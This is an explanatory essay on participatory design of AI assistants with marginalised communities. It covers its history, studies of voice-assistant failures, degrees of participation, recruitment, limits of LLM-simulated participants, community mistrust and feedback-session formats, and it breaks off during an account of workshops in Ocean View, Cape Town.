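# Participatory design of AI assistants with marginalised communities

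## What participatory design is and why it is used for AI assistants

Participatory design gives the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, a share in the decisions about its design. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Researchers now apply it to AI assistants, such as chatbots and voice systems, often with marginalised communities, meaning groups with little power over the institutions and technologies that affect them. For example, a voice assistant that answers health questions for older people in a poor district may fail to recognise their dialect, or may give advice they have good reason to distrust. Participatory design lets them help decide what the assistant tells its users, how it sounds, and whether to build it.

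### From workplaces to AI

In the late 1970s, researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran joint projects because workers feared that computers would replace them or take the skill out of their jobs. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the projects treated the computer as a tool under a skilled worker's control, whereas the usual approach treated it as a system workers had to adapt to. Designers studied how people did their work, and workers learned what the technology could do. This "mutual learning" is still a core principle of participatory design.

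The workers' influence depended on their unions. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, point out that UTOPIA, one of the early union projects, produced a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so a body independent of the employer could insist on the result. They also object to purely Scandinavian histories of participatory design, which leave out Latin America, where the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda and the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire treated joint research and learning as a means of liberation. According to Pandey and Saxena, North American researchers who took up participatory design turned a political project into a design method.

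Participatory design resembles user-centred design and co-design. In user-centred design, designers ask users what they need and later test designs on them. In co-design, users and designers create something together throughout, usually without an explicit political aim. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "participatory design" for work that also aims to challenge who holds power over the technology.

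In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) counts a project as participatory if it develops, deploys or maintains an AI system and has a documented mechanism through which affected people can influence decisions about that system. User testing that gives participants no influence over decisions does not qualify. Among the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas, people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model.

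Cost explains some of that. Training a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products run on, can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues see no way for a community process to overcome that barrier. They focus instead on the systems that developers build on top of these models. Most new assistants are such systems, and some of their parts are much easier to change than others.

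### The parts of an assistant

When a woman asks a smart speaker what her blood pressure should be, speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, then composes a reply. The developer steers the model with written instructions that accompany every question, for example to keep sentences short or to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The developer can also supply reference content, such as a clinic's leaflets, for the model to draw on. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound, in a voice with a particular accent and apparent age. The persona is the character the assistant presents to her, including its name, picture, role and manner of speaking. A text chatbot needs neither speech recognition nor speech synthesis.

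An error in one part of this chain can affect the parts after it. If the recogniser writes down the wrong medicine, the model may compose a fluent answer about that medicine. Communities can also change some parts more easily than others. A group of residents can rewrite instructions and leaflets in a few meetings, and can choose among voices and personas. Adapting a speech recogniser takes many hours of recordings, and the foundation model usually belongs to a large company that has no contact with the group.

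### Who counts as marginalised

Researchers often use the word "marginalised" without defining it, according to *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, a 2022 literature review. The review itself uses a broad definition that includes disability, sexual orientation, poverty, immigration status and race, along with experiences such as sex work and human trafficking. In machine learning, marginalisation also has a technical side. Training data often omit or misrepresent marginalised groups, whose language and behaviour may differ from the majority's, according to *Position: Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities* (2024), which also accepts that any definition is social and political.

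Some researchers who use the term "marginalised" also criticise it. *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022) prefers "marginalized" to "underserved" or "vulnerable", but concedes that any name imposed from outside is a problem, and uses a community's own name for itself where it can. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of computing research on LGBTQ+ people, objects more strongly that researchers tend to assume all marginalised people are alike and to see queer people only through stigma. The term is also too broad to be much use in recruiting participants to help design an assistant. A deaf teenager and a retired Black factory worker may both qualify, but they will run into different faults in the assistant.

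### Two studies of people whom voice assistants failed

Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied a much narrower group, Black adults aged 50 to 89 in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit. Between March 2020 and January 2021 they recruited 34 people and analysed the sessions of the 30 who stayed, 25 of whom were women. Most had never used a smart speaker.

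Participants first kept a paper diary for five days. Each day's page showed a website or a device, and they wrote down which health questions they would ask it. Researchers then interviewed them about the diaries. Participants did not use the device until the last stage, when each tried a Google Home speaker one-to-one with a researcher. They worked through a set of health scenarios and then suggested how an ideal device would behave. They made 12 to 13 queries each on average. The most common health topics were managing a chronic illness and taking medication, with 39 queries each.

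All but two participants had trouble with the speaker's wake phrase. The speaker also cut people off. When a person with borderline diabetes asked about preventing diabetes, it picked up only half the sentence and replied with general information on glucose intolerance. Sometimes it gave a stock apology until the person found another wording, as when "How do I find if I'm diabetic" failed but "what do I do if I'm diabetic" worked.

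Some participants dropped the question and asked about something else. Others described code-switching, changing one's accent, dialect or language to suit the listener. They flattened their tone of voice or avoided words such as "fixin" from African American English, a family of rule-governed varieties that many Black Americans use. One participant said that Black people did this "all the time now, depending on who you are talking to". Many participants blamed their own skills when the device failed. In an interview with Harris (2022), *Inclusive design and research methods will lead to more innovative, intelligent technology*, Harrington said "You can't tell a community what they need" and gave this self-blame as a reason for participatory design.

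It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from dialect. Harrington and colleagues note that older users in general struggle with wake phrases, and the study had no comparison group of white older adults. The researchers still think cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age does. The interviews are good evidence that people felt obliged to change how they spoke, but weaker evidence that changing dialect made the device work. The sample also leaned towards educated people, and the 19 remote participants needed a computer.

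Wenzel et al. (2023), in *Cross-Race Psychological Responses to Failures of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran an experiment with a comparison group. They recruited 54 Black and 54 white adults from five American cities, all regular users of voice technology, with an average age just under 26. On a video call, each participant made requests to what seemed to be a new voice assistant, such as asking for the weather, a song or a timer. A researcher selected every reply and played it in a synthetic voice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a high-error version, in which 35.7% of the replies were wrong, or a low-error version, in which 7.1% were. The errors included playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and setting a 13-second timer instead of a 30-second one.

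Black participants who encountered many errors reported more self-consciousness, a less positive mood and lower self-esteem, both personally and as members of their group, than Black participants who encountered few. They also rated the assistant lower, at 4.46 on average against 5.30. White participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 with many errors, 4.77 with few). The errors lowered their self-esteem too, but by less, and barely affected them on most other measures. Wenzel et al. conclude that Black users experience these failures as microaggressions, which are small everyday slights that convey disrespect for a person's race, intended or not.

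The great strength of the design is that everyone in the high-error condition encountered the same scripted mistakes, so better recognition of white speakers cannot explain the gap. But the experiment was unlike daily life, because the researchers measured feelings straight after one short session and took their high error rate from earlier tests of speech recognisers on Black speakers. Those tests counted wrong words, and a recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong does not necessarily fail a third of the requests. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

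The technology in both studies is now out of date. The Google Home of 2020 did not use a large language model, whereas *Black Older Adults’ Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (2025) proposes using smart speakers with language models to deliver health programmes to older people at home. Language models handle loosely worded questions far better, so the diabetes query above should now be easy to answer. They help less when the speech recogniser has already transcribed the wrong words, which has happened more often to some groups of speakers than to others. Wenzel et al. measured people's reactions, which newer software changes mainly by making fewer mistakes.

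Neither study tested whether an assistant improves when such users help to design it. Wenzel et al. did not propose specific remedies because they thought marginalised users should help to work them out. Wenzel and Kaufman began this work in *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) with 16 people in Pittsburgh, nearly all of them multilingual or multicultural. The participants described a frustrating episode and drew their assistant as a person. From these sessions, the researchers identified six harms caused by poor service and suggested repairs, such as wording that blames the software for an error. They recruited only people with bad experiences, so the study cannot show how common the harms are.

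### How much participants decide

One reason to involve people in design is that it leads to better products, which Delgado and colleagues call the instrumental reason. They also give a normative reason, that people affected by a technology ought to have a say in it even if this doesn't improve the product. On either view, design should start with the problem rather than the technology. Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, want developers and communities to explore solutions together that "may or may not involve AI".

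How much say people get varies enormously, and the standard scale for it comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and arranged it in eight rungs:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are "non-participation". Officials set out to educate or cure people.
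- Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism". People may listen, speak and even advise, while officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of "citizen power". Residents negotiate as partners, then hold a majority of the seats, then run the programme.

Arnstein's examples show that an opinion can count for little without power or information. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suspected that playgrounds would have ranked lower if anyone had mentioned free health insurance. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents threatened to protest against the city's funding application and won a partnership. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff and organisers,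 and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council.

Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and hiring local people can be sincere or cynical on any rung. The ladder also leaves out obstacles to participation, such as officials' racism and the difficulty of organising a group that represents a neighbourhood. It is still used despite these limits. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies it to AI and places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the middle rungs, which represent tokenism.

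Delgado and colleagues reduce the scale to four modes of participation. The table applies them to an imagined city clinic that is planning a telephone assistant to answer older residents' questions about blood pressure.

| Mode | What participants do | At the imagined clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Residents rank three voices and fill in a survey on topics. The developers use the answers as they see fit. |
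| Include | Discuss options that others have set | Residents meet to weigh the clinic's options, such as whether the assistant should offer to call a nurse, and recommend one. |
| Collaborate | Create possible designs with the developers | Residents help to write sample answers and draft the persona. The clinic picks from the joint designs. |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | A residents' association holds the budget, hires the developers, and can drop the assistant and pay for more nurses. |

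A workshop could appear in any row, so the number of workshops is a poor guide to a project's mode of participation. Delgado and colleagues ask why a project needs participation, what is open for discussion, who is involved, and what form their participation takes. They found that most of the 80 projects they reviewed only consulted people, but they do not argue that every project should aim for ownership. The Google Home sessions in Chicago and Detroit also belong in the top row, since participants proposed features for a finished commercial product that they had no power to change.

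### Participation washing

The main criticism of participatory design is that consultation can legitimise decisions that have already been made. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They sort participation into work, consultation and justice. Work includes the unpaid labour people do for machine learning, often without realising it, when they solve picture puzzles to prove they are human. Consultation is short and episodic, and the workshops that cities require before approving a building project can become a performance. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can easily offer one, because commitments to one place are hard to reconcile with a product that must spread to every market. They ask developers at least to seek consent and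 offer pay for the work.

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why the pattern survives so much criticism. They read 22 documents on three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's ordinance on surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can count and audit, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A demand not to deploy the system at all fits none of these forms, so it drops out of the record. Even a legal duty to consult may not help, because the agency then has to document the consultation in the same way. These are government systems, and three cases chosen for contrast cannot show how common the problem is. But the same thing could easily happen at the imagined clinic, which could log three hundred comments on the assistant's voice even though nobody had been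 free to question whether the clinic should have an assistant.

One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but that this was still better than nothing. That can be true if the decision is still open. Arnstein reports that planners in Denver assumed residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that these shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques when nobody else nearby would, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead of giving lessons.

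## Choosing whom to involve and earning their trust

The planners in Denver learned why residents used overpriced shops by talking to the shops' customers. A team building an assistant must first find people with that kind of first-hand knowledge, and how it recruits largely determines whom it hears from. Many of the people it most needs to hear from have good reasons to ignore the invitation.

### How AI projects recruit

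In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved people outside the development team, and interviewed five researchers about how they recruit. The projects included machine translation for African languages, an online farm market in Uganda and a study of AI in homeless services.

Teams most often recruited future users of the system (24 projects) or people who supplied or labelled its data (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would make decisions about. Some teams left a group out because it was hard to reach or only indirectly affected. For example, the developers of one hospital tool worked with clinicians but not patients. Researchers started the recruiting in 24 projects and participants in five, sometimes by bringing a problem to the researchers.

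Teams most often recruited participants through organisations such as charities, employers and social services (22 projects), followed by advertising and online platforms (17), personal networks (10) and events (6). Many teams used more than one of these methods.

Only 17 of the 37 teams documented how they had recruited every group that took part. Teams seldom published failed attempts at recruitment, although the interviewees described many. Kim and colleagues want researchers to publish refusals, which would show which communities are missing and perhaps why. Without records of recruitment and refusals, readers cannot tell whether the "community members" who approved an assistant were a cross-section of the district or friends of the project leader.

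All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Cold calls had mixed results, and a colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. An interviewee who worked at a non-profit made cold calls anyway, because familiar contacts tended to share the same interests. Another interviewee left out a relevant group because obstacles such as ethics approval might have added years to the study, but later regretted it and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

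Kim and colleagues found these five people through their own networks and interviewed no community organisations, which may remember the same collaborations differently.

### Whom each channel misses

A community partner is a local organisation or leader who works with the developers and already has the participants' trust. A partner can bring in people who would ignore a leaflet from a university. But it is less likely to reach people who have no contact with it or have fallen out with it, and its staff choose whom to introduce. If the imagined clinic recruited through its own patients' group, it would miss the residents who avoid the clinic, and they may have the most use for telephone advice.

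Advertising on social media reaches people who belong to no organisation, and it can find a small group scattered over a large area. It misses people who are rarely online or cannot read the language of the advertisement. In snowball sampling, each participant invites acquaintances. This suits groups that are wary of strangers, but the sample depends on the social ties of the first few participants, so it tends to miss isolated people and those who keep quiet about belonging to the group.

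Paid online panels such as Prolific are quicker, but their members have signed up to take part in studies, so they are used to computers and research. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) wanted about 40 people in each of several groups to test a customer-service assistant, but found only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 or over. In Nigeria, where Prolific was of little use, they used snowball sampling instead. Online surveys also attract fake participants and AI-written answers, which Pew researchers consider a growing threat (quoted in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

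Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, used all these channels at once when designing a chatbot to ask people from ethnic minorities in the UK about their sexual health and advise them on testing. Between January and August 2022 they asked more than 30 charities and community organisations to pass on their advertisement. They left posters and leaflets in shops, community centres and religious groups, hired a leafleting agency in Manchester, bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, recruited through Prolific and went on the radio. Students and "community champions" told people they knew about the project. Positive East, a partner organisation in London that offers HIV testing, handed out leaflets during its outreach work.

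The campaign succeeded in recruiting an ethnically diverse group but largely missed older and less educated people. Of the 1,287 survey respondents, 28% were Asian, 26% Black and 28% White. About 60% were in their twenties, fewer than 7% were 50 or over, and 64% had a degree. Nadarzynski and colleagues suspect that the campaign also missed people with little access to technology or healthcare, but they did not ask about income or smartphones. They also could not tell which channel had brought in which respondents, so other teams cannot use the study to decide which channels to fund. A separate web link for each channel would have given at least a rough answer.

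### Stand-ins for the community

When recruiting is slow or expensive, a team may ask somebody else to speak for the community. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, and found that stand-ins were common. One project on educational AI asked teachers to think like children. In another, a participant trained a model of their own preferences, which would then vote for them indefinitely on how to allocate resources, even if they changed their mind.

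Teams limited participation mainly because they were short of time and money. One interviewee called full participation "an absurd argument", because a participant who helped with every decision would have no life left. That is a fair point about participants' time, but it does not show that the team has chosen the right substitute for full participation. Delgado and colleagues found that project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder.

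Designers who imagine themselves as users make the weakest stand-ins. Sighted researchers have worn blindfolds to simulate blindness, for instance, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that people in such simulations do not behave as disabled people do. Advocates and relatives know far more, though their interests can differ from those of the people they speak for. Carers and relatives of autistic people may press for medical treatment when autistic people would rather have accommodations and less stigma. An advocacy organisation can negotiate with a developer and will probably still exist next year, but its director may not know what it is like to call the assistant and be misheard.

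A newer kind of stand-in is a language model instructed to answer as, say, a 70-year-old Black woman from Detroit. Several companies sell panels of simulated respondents, and these panels are cheap. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) explains that participatory work with people who have complex needs, by contrast, takes a lot of resources and is hard to scale. Researchers can also put distressing questions to a simulation without upsetting anyone.

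### Tests of simulated participants

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which set the models' answers resembled more.

When asked what life is like for a member of the group, models posing as people with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people, so the problem was not confined to marginalised groups. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The problem disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message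 was offensive.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain that online text rarely records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well come from a sighted writer. They add that training rewards a model for the most likely answer, which tends to erase differences within a group.

Those models are now old, but later tests have found similar faults. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared posts by simulated disabled people with posts by real disabled people and found the simulated posts too cheerful. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), simulated Hispanic and Middle Eastern people gave less varied answers than other simulated groups. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 AI-written personas with human responses and found that the models overused racial markers and culturally coded language.

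In the most thorough test, *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave 14 models real Americans' answers to eight survey questions, along with details such as race, religion and income. The models then had to predict the same people's answers to other questions. Where two groups' real answers differed, the typical model predicted a difference only about a fifth as large.

In one survey, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say that the government should not prioritise reducing inequality. Seven of the eleven main models estimated a difference of no more than five points. A conventional statistical model, fitted to other people's answers to the same question, estimated a gap of 17 points.

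The typical language model reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. The models also got the direction of some differences wrong. In the survey, people of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to think American ancestry important for being truly American, but six of the eleven models predicted the opposite. Larger models made fewer errors, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of the group differences in one survey, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

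These errors are awkward for a team designing an assistant, because the team holds sessions to learn what residents think. It can look up a district's average income without them.

Simulated users can also mislead a team about how well its assistant works. Seshadri and colleagues had people and simulated users carry out the same shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by typing to an assistant that ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o. The assistant completed 51% of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52% and 33%. Results from simulated users were wrong by about 12 points on average for Standard American English and 20 for African American English. The simulated user had no instructions to imitate either dialect, so the experiment shows the danger of testing with one generic customer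 but does not show how well a model can imitate an older Black customer.

Models can do better when they are given detailed information about an individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study that built "digital twins" of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. On a standard American social survey, the twins reached a relative accuracy of 85%, measured against how consistently people repeat their own answers. But this approach requires recruiting and interviewing people first, which is the work a team usually hopes to avoid.

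Simulation has more modest uses before real participants arrive. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes using it to find questions that demographic groups might interpret differently, so that researchers can reword them. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool designers can use to examine their assumptions about neurodivergent users, and rules out using it in place of those users. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models invented some differences between age and gender groups and flattened others, so it recommends simulation for refining study plans.

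Even a perfectly accurate simulation of a resident could give an opinion but could not refuse consent, bargain, or hold the clinic to a promise. On the scale of four modes, it could at best replace a consultation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government with a duty to consult a community cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say.

### Where mistrust comes from

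Past research is one reason people decline to take part. One interviewee told Kim and colleagues that researchers are "always working in the wake" of whatever their university has done to a community. Community groups had told another that they would not accept researchers who "parachute" in, publish and leave. Three of the five interviewees said they had built algorithms for non-profits that later stopped using them. In some cases the researchers had moved to another university, and in others the non-profit had changed how it collected data, so the algorithm no longer worked. The researcher may still publish a paper on such a project, while the organisation has software that nobody maintains.

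Unfair treatment by public services also affects trust. Nadarzynski and colleagues note that people from ethnic minorities are more likely to distrust health professionals. Some of their interviewees worried about questions on ethnicity, and one thought sexual behaviour was a much better indicator of a person's risk than skin colour.

Others know AI mainly as something the police use. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) work with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice in the United States. Restorative justice brings people who have caused harm together with those they have harmed, to repair the damage rather than punish. Practitioners of transformative justice also look at the social conditions behind the harm. Many practitioners belong to a wider movement to end mass imprisonment. Wang, Epps and colleagues point out that police have wrongly arrested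 people, the vast majority of them Black, because of faulty facial recognition. Practitioners who work with people hurt by the prison system have little reason to welcome another AI product.

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that communities with a history of monitoring by the state or by companies may reject an assistant even if it works perfectly. They say this is especially likely if it listens all the time or its makers are vague about what data they keep.

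Cunningham and colleagues argue that people whom a speech system often misunderstands stop using it, so its developers receive fewer corrections and less speech from them. The system then improves more slowly for that group, and mistrust deepens. This mechanism is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Mistrust as a rational response to risk

Cunningham and colleagues regard mistrust as "a rational response to risk", whereas a product team may see it as a fault in users' attitudes and try to fix it with better publicity or a friendlier persona. A woman who tells a clinic's assistant how much she drinks, for example, might get useful advice, but the assistant might also mishear her or keep a record that later reaches her employer. She cannot inspect the system, so she judges it by how similar institutions have treated her and people she knows. If they have treated her badly, it is reasonable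 for her to expect the same again.

She also has more to lose from wrongly trusting the assistant than from wrongly avoiding it, since she may lose her job rather than one source of advice. Caution can therefore make sense even if most assistants are harmless.

A reasonable belief can still be false, though. The clinic may have protected its records well, and by staying away the woman could miss a test she needs. The CASA survey offers only weak support for the view that attitudes are the problem. People's attitudes towards sexual health chatbots were the strongest predictor of how comfortable they felt telling one sensitive things, and comfort did not differ significantly between ethnic groups. But liking such chatbots and feeling comfortable with them are almost the same attitude, so the link explains little. People who deeply distrust research were also unlikely to fill in a researcher's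 survey.

If people mistrust an assistant that is risky, the team should make it safer. If the assistant is already safe, the team should offer evidence that people can check, such as a short data retention period that a community partner can verify. A team that aims only to increase trust might do so by giving the assistant a warmer voice without reducing the risk, which would leave users worse off than when they were suspicious.

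Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting abandoned conversations, opt-outs and repeated corrections as signs of mistrust, as well as asking people directly. They also accept that a community may sometimes prefer that a system not recognise or record its speech at all. A team that takes mistrust seriously has to be ready to end up with fewer users than planned, or with no assistant.

### Terms that can earn trust

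Researchers mostly draw on experience to argue for particular terms of engagement, and they have rarely compared projects with and without those terms. The evidence is therefore weaker than their confident advice suggests.

Kim and colleagues' interviewees preferred organisations that had their own ties to the community and enough staff to collaborate. One interviewee had found it promising to approach a non-profit's director of advocacy or programming. One collaboration broke down just before deployment, even though the non-profit's chief executive had been very keen at the start. The researcher involved later thought that the non-profit should have attended many more meetings, including technical ones.

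In the CASA study, Positive East distributed leaflets, and interviewees tried its existing chatbot, Pat. An advisory group of six people from minority ethnic groups met seven times, helped to analyse the data and refined the design. This involved the group considerably more than a survey would have, but Nadarzynski and colleagues describe no decision that the group made alone.

CASA gave interviewees a £45 voucher for an hour, whereas survey respondents could only enter a draw for one of three £100 prizes. Organisations need money too. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that a partner's staff do a lot of coordinating and should be paid for it, and another said that such projects are harder to fund than defence work. The same research suggests that pay alone does not create trust, because an offer of money from an unknown organisation can look like "weird marketing research".

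*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes work with radiation oncologists, doctors who treat cancer with radiation, for whom payment hardly mattered. They saw AI as a threat to their jobs and the researchers as its representatives. The researchers spent months advising on the doctors' AI projects without asking for anything in return, and eventually worked with 42 hospital staff. Because these doctors were well paid, their case doesn't show whether poor residents should take part unpaid, but a team can still offer something useful before it asks for help. *The urban right to AI* combines pay with workshops in which participants learn to question AI systems, a benefit they keep even if the project fails.

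The people Nadarzynski and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to begin by telling them who had made it, what it could not do, how it stored their answers and who could see them. They also wanted a reason for each question. One participant was willing to give demographic details if the chatbot explained how clinics would use them and asked permission first. An invitation to a design session should give people the same kinds of information before they consent. If the session produces voice recordings, people also need to know who will own them.

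Teams often cannot offer communities the right to stop a project. Delgado and colleagues (2021) heard from people in the public sector that legislation already required some risk-assessment tools, so the public could discuss how to use them but not whether to. Cunningham and colleagues want communities to help decide whether a speech system goes into use, and to be able to withdraw their recordings. Participants' approval means more when they could have refused. Whether the right to stop a project makes people more willing to join is unknown, partly because most projects only consult them.

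A team that cannot offer participants a veto can at least say so in the invitation. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), an account of an AI business-planning tool at a community workshop in Pittsburgh, repeats other scholars' warning that participation can co-opt and harm people who do not know why a project uses AI or how much power they have. A clinic, for example, could tell residents that they will choose the assistant's voice and approve the sample answers, that the clinic has already chosen the underlying model, and that nobody has yet decided whether the assistant will launch. Some residents would decline on those terms before giving up an evening to take part.

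For the restorative justice project, Wang, Epps and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of experience between them. Seven were people of colour. Six of the nine came to a later "dreaming session", where the researchers presented their findings so that the practitioners could correct them. After a short introduction to AI, the practitioners split into three groups, and each group imagined how technology might help them mediate a conflict.

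The practitioners were open to using AI to prepare agendas, draft emails, write educational material and produce the statistics that funders ask for. None of these tasks has AI deal directly with people in a dispute. Before choosing a model, the researchers turned the practitioners' principles from the interviews into 12 questions for judging a model's answers, such as whether it avoids words like "punishment" and recognises differences in power.

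Three of the four researchers had been through transformative or restorative justice processes themselves, which probably helped. However, the practitioners also liked the idea of recording sessions and having AI analyse the tone, and they were partly standing in for the people who would be recorded, who had no part in the discussion. In 2025 the team was still gathering material for its tests and had no finished assistant. The project shows that wary people may be willing to set conditions for using AI, but nobody yet knows whether they would trust the finished product.

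Community groups ask researchers to stay involved after a study ends, but academic careers make this difficult. Students graduate, researchers change universities, and one interviewee told Kim and colleagues that there is little funding for maintaining systems. Some senior researchers deal with this by keeping up relationships with several organisations for years and finding projects for students within them. In one such case, a non-profit decided not to use the algorithm in its daily work but still benefited, because the research had taken care of important administrative tasks.

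## Running early feedback sessions

Once people have agreed to take part, the team has to decide how to ask for their views. Often there is no assistant for them to try yet, and some participants will never have used one. Teams' approaches range from a two-hour discussion to workshops spread over months.

### The main formats

| Format | What happens | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
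| Focus group | A moderator leads a discussion, usually among six to eight people | Hearing quickly how people compare their experiences | People may go along with the group or keep private matters to themselves |
| Multi-day workshop | The same people meet several times, learn about the technology and make designs | Informed opinions and detailed proposals | It takes a lot of time, so people drop out |
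| Speculative design | Participants imagine future systems and their consequences, whether or not anyone could build them | Learning what people value and fear before the team commits to a product | Many of the ideas never become products |
| Diary | Participants record at home what they do with technology, or what they would ask it | Everyday needs that people forget in an interview | Participants do most of the work |
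| Wizard of Oz test | A hidden person operates what looks like a working assistant | Reactions to a conversation before the software exists | The operator may understand people better than real software would |

Many projects combine formats. For instance, the Google Home study in Chicago and Detroit began with a diary and ended with each participant trying the speaker.

Health researchers have compared some of these formats. In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test*, five focus groups with 33 people produced 30 different points, 15 individual interviews produced 29, and 32 questionnaires produced 21. The interviews produced almost as many points as the focus groups with fewer than half the people, but took 15 appointments instead of five. *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* reports a similar trade-off, in which focus groups saved time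 and interviews yielded more themes. Neither study involved an AI assistant, and counting points doesn't measure their importance. Still, questionnaires seem a poor way to discover problems the team has not thought of.

According to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, focus group members may slip into groupthink, defer to someone with more power, or avoid sensitive topics. A resident who cannot read well may never mention it in front of neighbours, so a team that needs to know should also offer private interviews.

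Diaries let people take part without joining a group, but keeping one can be too much work. In *Rethinking digital and AI inclusion*, Soldatic, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 disabled people from migrant backgrounds in Australia. They planned to have participants document their daily use of technology in photos, notes, videos and voice memos. Many found this overwhelming, so the researchers switched to interviews and conversations between participants, and hired a disability film company to record people using their devices. They also cut online workshops from four hours to 90 minutes. The five-day paper diary in Chicago and Detroit required much less of participants.

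Creative exercises suit some people better than others. Some of Soldatic and colleagues' participants drew clear pictures of the technology in their daily lives, but one could not convey in a drawing how video games had helped with learning to drive. The researchers added guided discussions for people who found drawing difficult. They also found that more than half of the participants had a limited understanding of AI, and wrote an illustrated booklet in simple English before asking anyone to create something with AI. Without this preparation, a team may record opinions about a technology that participants have misunderstood.

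### Three days in Ocean View

In *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026) spent a whole day on preparation. They ran three workshops in Ocean View, a poor township on the edge of Cape Town. The apartheid government set up the township in 1968 for people it had forced out of nearby areas and classified as "Coloured", a category that included South Africans of Indian, Malay, Chinese and Khoi descent.

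The community partner was Art Vibrations, a local organisation that works with young people through the performing arts. The university's research group had already worked in Ocean View for eight years. Two of the partner's leaders, Jasmine Mazwi and Alvin Castro, planned the workshops with the researchers, trained in research ethics, helped to run the sessions and co-authored the paper. They recruited 24 people they knew who said they could attend all three dates. The recruits were aged 17 to 60 and included teachers, home farmers, musicians and dancers.

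Each participant received 200 rand (about $12) in phone credit to try out AI tools, and 300 rand (about $18) for taking part in all the workshops. Each workshop lasted six or seven hours, so the total comes to roughly $1.50 an hour. The workshops took place at weekends between late 2024 and February 2025. Oluwatuyi and colleagues say the study began in November, but their schedule dates the first workshop to 19 October.

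Before the first workshop, the organisers asked local artists to make work that answered the question "What does AI mean to you?", without telling them how AI works. At the workshop, a dancer performed a robotic solo, a singer presented an AI-generated rap and a painter showed an abstract picture. The works gave people with no technical background something to react to. Mazwi then led a discussion of what AI might do to jobs and skills in Ocean View.

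Participants tried Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, a video generator and a farming chatbot. They also looked at an AI-managed system for growing plants without soil, which researchers had installed on site. They then split into four groups by interest, each with at least one facilitator from Art Vibrations, and wrote down what AI meant to them and what it could do for them.

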